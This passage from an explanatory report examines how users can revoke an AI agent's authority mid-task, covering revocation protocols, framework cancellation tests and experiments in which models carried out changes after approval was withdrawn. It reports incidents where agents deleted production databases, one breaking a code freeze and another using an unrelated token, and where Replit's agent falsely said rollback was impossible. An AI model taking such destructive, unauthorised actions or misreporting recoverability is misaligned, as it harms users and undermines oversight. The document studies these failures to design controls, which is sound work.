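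In the hotel task, the results therefore apply best to the calendar entry, as long as nobody else has acted on it. For the room, a checkpoint system could at most keep a record of the booking, so that the agent could cancel it and wouldn't pay twice. The refund and the deletion of data that vendors had received would still depend on those companies.

Researchers could study these cases without involving real companies by adding simulated ones to an existing benchmark. A hotel could stop giving refunds two days before arrival, and a vendor could copy the user's data when the agent clicks to consent and delete it only on request. The score would depend on whether the agent contacted each company in time and correctly reported what it couldn't get back.

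## Tests of revoking an agent's authority during a task

A user can repair an agent's mistakes more easily once the agent has stopped making changes. She can tell it to stop, or revoke its authority, but work it has already passed on may still take effect.

### Four things still under way

Suppose the user in Berlin has also asked for an airport taxi and a restaurant table. At 10:00 the booking site gives her agent an access token, a string of characters that a program presents to show it has permission. The token is valid for an hour. At 10:20 she calls off the trip and revokes the agent's authority.

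| Under way at 10:20 | What can still happen | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The €260 room payment, sent a moment earlier | The booking site accepts it | The site learns of the revocation in time and refuses |
| A taxi order in a queue, due to go out at 10:25 | The program that empties the queue sends it | Someone deletes the order, or the taxi company refuses it |
| A helper agent with its own login for the restaurant site | It books a table and pays a deposit | Someone revokes the helper's login too |
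| The access token, valid until 11:00 | Any program with a copy can use it | The booking site checks whether the token is still valid |

Even the software that runs the agent may not stop cleanly. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests used small programs without a language model, so the results depend only on the framework. In all six, a tool could still change something after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran in a separate thread, a part of the program that keeps running by itself. The framework stopped waiting for the tool, but the tool kept working. In three of those five, tools written in another style stopped properly, though the user would not see this difference.

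Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action. In all five, another action the agent had started in parallel could take effect during the pause, before the user could prevent it by saying no. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real language models. In more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't arise.

### What a complete stop would mean

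*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines a permission as completely stopped when no service on an agreed list will accept another action under it, and a record accounts for every relevant action each service accepted before it began refusing. Work that the user has authorised separately may continue.

In the hotel task, a complete stop would take five steps:

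1. At 10:20 a central record marks the permission as withdrawn. Nobody can now use it to issue new tokens or authorise new helpers.
2. The booking site, the taxi company and the restaurant site each begin to refuse requests made under the old permission. If the booking site's block starts at 10:20:05, a payment that arrives at 10:20:01 still goes through.
3. Each company reports what it accepted before its block and what is still open. The payment appears in this report.
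4. The software matches every message between the companies' systems with a record of what became of it. Otherwise, each company could truthfully report that it had nothing waiting while a taxi order was travelling between them.
5. If everything matches, the software issues a certificate that the old permission can have no further effect.

If a known item is still open, the result is "not stopped". If information is missing, the result is "can't tell", and waiting longer doesn't turn it into a success.

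Zhu and Wang prove the guarantee under demanding assumptions. The list must include every service the agent's work could reach, and no action may bypass a service's block. The records must be complete, survive crashes, resist forgery, and link each helper and message to the permission behind it. If the booking site offers no block, no reliable expiry and no way to find out what is pending, the result stays "can't tell". No method could fix this, because a site with a delayed booking would look the same from outside as a site with nothing pending.

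The researchers ran 17 test scenarios on a local system, with harmless records in place of real bookings. In the main comparison, their software intervened after a worker program had scheduled an action.

| Intervention | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|
| Cancel the task | Accepted in 2 of 2 runs |
| Cancel it and withdraw the permission centrally | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Do both and block the permission at the receiving service | Refused in 2 of 2 |

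The block also held after a restart, and it stopped a program that had loaded the permission before it was withdrawn. All 17 scenarios ended as specified, and a separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected 44 falsified records. The comparison shows that the block at the receiving service is the part that stops a late action. The software follows fixed rules, so the small number of runs is a less serious limitation than the artificial setting, which included no real booking site.

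### Which helpers should lose their authority

The simplest way to revoke a helper's authority is to also revoke that of every agent below it, but this can stop work the user still wants. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) propose a more precise rule, under which a helper keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of delegation leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the user.

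Suppose the user has allowed both a trip agent and an office agent to book restaurants. Each has passed this permission to the same booking helper, which has passed it to a payment helper:

- User → trip agent → booking helper → payment helper
- User → office agent → booking helper → payment helper

She now cuts the link between the trip agent and the booking helper. The agents that should lose authority are those that a chain reached before the cut, minus those that a chain still reaches:

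{trip agent, office agent, booking helper, payment helper} − {trip agent, office agent, booking helper, payment helper} = nobody

Both helpers remain authorised through the office agent. If she also cuts the office agent's link to the booking helper, no chain reaches either helper, and both lose their authority.

The software has to consider the two cuts together. Neither cut removes anyone on its own, so adding up their separate results would leave both helpers active. This shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 randomly generated sets of cuts.

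The booking helper's remaining permission shouldn't allow it to finish the Lisbon booking. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, work that began under a withdrawn permission can continue only after a new decision authorises exactly that work under another permission. Otherwise, the helper could use the office agent's permission to continue what the user had just stopped. Under VERA's rule, either agent's permission is enough, so the rule also doesn't fit a company that requires approval from both.

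Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 500 runs of LangGraph workflows. In 320 cases where a helper had another valid chain, VERA preserved the helper's authority, while revoking everything below the cut removed it. A method that covered only one organisation's agents gave an incomplete answer in all 880 cases where an agent outside that organisation should have lost authority. These results largely follow from how the methods are defined. The test is more informative about whether agent software produces shared helpers and the signed records needed to apply the rule. But the 500 runs repeated only 25 combinations of workflow and input, so they provide little evidence of how common such helpers are.

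### How long old authority can last

VERA determines which agents should lose authority but doesn't notify them. Notifying a helper is harder when another company runs it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that an organisation becomes less able to apply controls as its agents deal with those of other organisations.

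To budget for actions taken under old authority, Liu and colleagues suggest this formula:

requests per minute × (token lifetime + delivery delay)

If a helper makes two requests a minute, its token lasts 60 minutes and news of the revocation takes one minute to arrive, the helper can make up to 2 × (60 + 1) = 122 requests after its authority is revoked. With a five-minute token, the limit falls to 12. Shorter tokens limit the damage, but the helper has to renew them more often and may have to stop working if it can't reach the service that issues them.

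### Checking once or at the last moment

Suppose an agent reads the user's approval at 10:15 and prepares a payment. The user revokes the approval at 10:20, and the agent submits the payment at 10:21. If the agent checked the approval only at 10:15, it would miss the revocation. A second check just before submission leaves less time for this to happen, but the user could still revoke the approval between that check and the payment.

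*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) closes this gap by having the service that makes the change run the check and make the change in one indivisible step. The service checks that the permission is still valid, that it covers this exact action, and that the facts it depended on still hold. If the user approved a room at €260 and the price is now €290, the check fails.

An experiment tested whether language models could manage without this protection. The models' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions held. During each task, the approval's owner withdrew it or changed something it depended on. The model either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the model completed the task with an unauthorised change. Each figure is out of 36 runs unless the table gives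 another total.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. In the runs without a signal, the models could not have discovered some of the changes. But when they could have found the change by reading again, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of 14 cases and Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol because that model used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, whereas Sonnet did so in only 12. A clear notice therefore protects users of the stronger models fairly well, provided it arrives before the agent sends its request. A service that checks authority itself doesn't depend on the model noticing the change.

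Such checks take little time, and the delays in Khan's and Santos-Grueiro's systems would not matter for a hotel booking. Khan's gate, which every change has to pass through, added about a millisecond per change. Santos-Grueiro's software added less than a millisecond to requests that took 47 to 57 milliseconds, though this is compared with a simpler authority check rather than with no check.

A revocation can still come too late when one service manages the approval and another makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use pass for the exact action, and the booking site uses up the pass as it records the booking. If the user revokes her approval after the service issues the pass, the pass still works until it expires. With a 30-second pass and clocks that are each accurate to within one second, the booking could go through up to 30 + 2 × 1 = 32 seconds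 after the pass was issued. Preventing this would require passes that the approval service can revoke, or a joint commit by both services.

Checks can also end a permission when the agent no longer needs it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested a system that withdraws a coding agent's access to a resource once the agent has finished the relevant part of its task. The system refused all ten later attempts to reuse the access, while a version without revocation allowed all ten. However, an action the system allowed earlier may still be under way, so the receiving service would have to check it again.

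### What revocation can't take back

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of research on agents' permissions, Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain that the effect of revoking an agent's authority depends on how far an action has progressed. Revoking access to the user's calendar prevents the agent from reading it again, but doesn't remove what the agent has already copied. Once the agent has submitted a payment, only the payment service can stop it. If vendors have received the user's travel dates, revocation can't undo the disclosure.

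If the connection drops during a €260 payment, revoking the agent's authority prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and treating the purchase as possibly complete until the service confirms what happened. If the user has set a €300 limit for the trip, the software should count the €260 as possibly spent before it lets another agent book anything.

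Revocation can even hinder repairs. If the booking site has accepted the payment, someone still has to cancel the room, and an agent without authority can't do that. Zhu and Wang treat such compensation as separate work that needs its own authorisation. The user could cancel the room herself or give the agent a new permission that covers only the cancellation.

### What current products promise

None of the products and protocols in these studies documents a guarantee of a complete stop. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to each other, both treat cancellation as a request to stop, without guaranteeing that all the underlying work has ended.

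Santos-Grueiro compared what several agent products and frameworks check when they carry out an approved action. LangChain's approval software and the OpenHands developer kit don't reread the approval. The OpenAI Agents SDK looks up a decision tied to the particular action and its details, and Claude Code, according to its documentation, rechecks where a file path leads before opening the file. Each of these checks covers only part of what a complete stop requires. The documentation for OpenAI's Codex doesn't state what a one-time approval covers.

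Santos-Grueiro collected 17 faults of this kind in released products, which the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting the script the user had approved.

The proposed protections are better supported by proofs than by field evidence. Software has checked Santos-Grueiro's proofs and those for the core of Khan's gate, but the proofs cover simplified models of the programs. Both researchers also tested their protections on working agent frameworks, and the protections blocked the unauthorised changes that had to pass through them. A browser agent that clicks "book" on an ordinary website would be protected only if the click had to pass through such a check. Khan did not test closed agent services that run on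 a provider's own computers, because outsiders can't install and examine that software.

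## Reports of agents' mistakes in real use

No product guarantees that a user can stop an agent completely, so it matters how often agents take actions that can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates this from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that its customers' agents request from other software. Anthropic had its model Claude rate the calls, and about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

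Roughly 8,000 calls in the sample were irreversible actions. At the same rate, a company's agents making a million calls a day would take 8,000 irreversible actions daily. The figure includes both mistakes and correct actions, and somebody probably wanted most of them.

The figure also doesn't measure the risk per task, because Anthropic couldn't group its customers' calls into sessions. Agents that make many small calls count for more in the sample, and software engineering makes up nearly half of it. If a booking agent reads ten pages and then pays for a non-refundable room, one of its 11 actions, or 9%, is irreversible.

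Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels mark 21% of the tools in their registry as irreversible, a much larger share. But this is a share of available tools rather than of calls, and agents may use tools that send or delete things much less often than tools that read.

Claude could rate an action as harder or easier to undo than it was. For example, deleting a database may look irreversible even though a backup exists, and clicking "accept all" may look harmless even though vendors receive the user's travel dates a moment later. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated.

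People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes classified calls as involving people when they did not. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for new users.

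Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring them, and it advises against rules that would require approval for every action. Monitoring suits programming, where someone can later undo a wrong edit to a file. It helps less when an action takes effect before the user has read what the agent is doing. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, asking the user only about those would lead to an average of 0.4 questions in a task of 50 calls (50 × 0.008). But the software would have to recognise irreversible actions in advance.

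### The database that the agent said was lost

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs programs from users' descriptions. The agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant it was supposed to change nothing.

Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that, after deleting the database, the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work. In posts included in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin says Replit also told him that all versions of the database had been destroyed. He then found that the rollback did work. He posted about both the deletion and the recovery on 18 July. Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted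 live data.

The agent's answer contradicted Replit's documentation at the time. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) quotes the documentation as including "any database changes" in a rollback. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the option. A user who believed the agent might have given up on the data or started re-entering it by hand, and new entries can make a later restoration harder.

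Replit apps had used a single database for both testing and live customer data, according to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. Replit responded by creating separate test and live databases and keeping the agent out of the live one by default. This makes a repeat less likely, but code and data may now have to be restored in separate steps. Replit explains in its current documentation that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and that the live database needs a separate restore. Someone who expected the 2025 behaviour could restore the old code but still have the damaged data.

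### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*), the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The volume, hosted by PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, held the live database.

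In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes that the agent deleted the company's production data in nine seconds, along with the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume. The agent had used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it also allowed deletions. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, replies that narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Crane had accepted a much broader permission than he knew, and the agent could use all of it.

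The agent's instructions forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, but the agent deleted the volume with a web request, which the wording of that rule didn't cover. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had broken its rules. That reply can't establish what led to the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to an accusation.

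Crane noticed quickly and within ten minutes had written publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, but more than 30 hours after the deletion he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway still had a copy of the data, because it keeps "disaster backups" at a separate location in case its equipment fails. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making direct contact. Most of the delay therefore came from reaching someone who could access the copy.

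News reports disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine writes that the company couldn't fully recover the data from recent months, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss". Both match what Crane wrote before the recovery. He later announced, in a post dated 27 April, that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the post, and Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) also reports the recovery. The two companies' later accounts are better evidence than the early reports, but the explicit claim that PocketOS got "all" its data back comes from Railway, which has an interest in saying so.

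Even with a complete copy, someone would have had to combine the recovered database with the entries PocketOS's customers had since made while working from the old backup. Abdelwahab doesn't explain how the companies did this. Newer customers were also missing from the old backup while the payment service continued to bill them, and Crane expected that to take weeks to sort out.

### An undo window for people only

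Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. But deletions made through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. The agent used the API, so Crane had no undo window. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete alone, such as one sent by text message. That would have protected him only if he had read the message carefully. The 48-hour delay would have been enough, because he noticed the loss within minutes. It also doesn't interrupt people who meant to delete their data.

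Another Railway customer had made the same API request on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS's agent did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), antjanlaban describes deleting the wrong volume, which held live data, while trying to fix a storage conflict. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the website, but didn't mention disaster backups. The customer later marked a duplicate thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), as solved, so the customer may have got the data back. Neither thread mentions an AI agent, but the case shows that a user can get a discouraging answer from a company's staff as well as from an agent.

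After the PocketOS rescue, docrocket-mad, a customer whose live database had lost its tables, asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (2026), about 20 minutes after the loss. The answer on Railway's forum was that the company could recover a deleted volume but couldn't reverse a command that someone had run inside a database on an intact volume. The customer had saved the database's files before restarting anything and was trying to reconstruct the records from its log. This thread doesn't mention an agent either, but an agent with access to a database could run the same command.

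| Case | Known timing | Copy that survived | Who could restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deletion and recovery reported on the same day | An earlier version in Replit's rollback system | The user |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted in 9 seconds, noticed within 10 minutes, restored two or three days later | Railway's disaster backup | Railway's staff |
| Wrong volume, April 2026 | Deleted at about 20:40 UTC on 13 April | Unknown | Unknown, and staff called the deletion permanent |
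| Lost tables, 2026 | Reported after about 20 minutes | The damaged database's files and log | The customer, if the reconstruction worked |

In these cases, noticing the mistake early was not enough to undo it. To recover its data, PocketOS needed a copy that the agent's token couldn't delete and people at Railway who could restore it. Needing outside help would put the deletion in Waghmare and Sufi's class R3, hard to recover.

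### Why unwanted consent rarely makes the news

The deletion was hard for Crane to miss, because people were arriving on Saturday morning to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. A user whose agent has given an unwanted consent would not see a similar sign that something had gone wrong.

When people notice and publicise one kind of mistake much more than another, public reports give a distorted picture of how common each is. Suppose, for illustration, that in one year agents delete valuable data 100 times and accept unwanted tracking 10,000 times. Owners notice 90 of the deletions and write publicly about ten. Users notice 100 of the consents and write publicly about one. There would then be ten public reports of deletions and one of consent, although agents accepted tracking 100 times as often as they deleted data.

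Incident registers that rely on the press share this distortion. Leib reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, and the case soon had entries in two registers. The 13 April deletion produced a support thread with a single reply. Registers can also repeat errors from press articles. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces an article that dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25", although that date was a Saturday.

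Published cases are an equally poor guide to the chance of recovery. A user who restores a file in five minutes has little reason to write about it, so recovery looks rarer than it is. But a founder whose complaint reaches millions of people may get help that an ordinary customer doesn't, which makes recovery look easier than it is.

Anthropic's sample avoids the first of these filters because it includes actions that nobody complained about. But Claude rated the actions without data on whether users later regretted them. To count unwanted consents, a company would have to search its agents' logs for clicks on consent banners and ask a sample of users whether they had wanted to give each consent.
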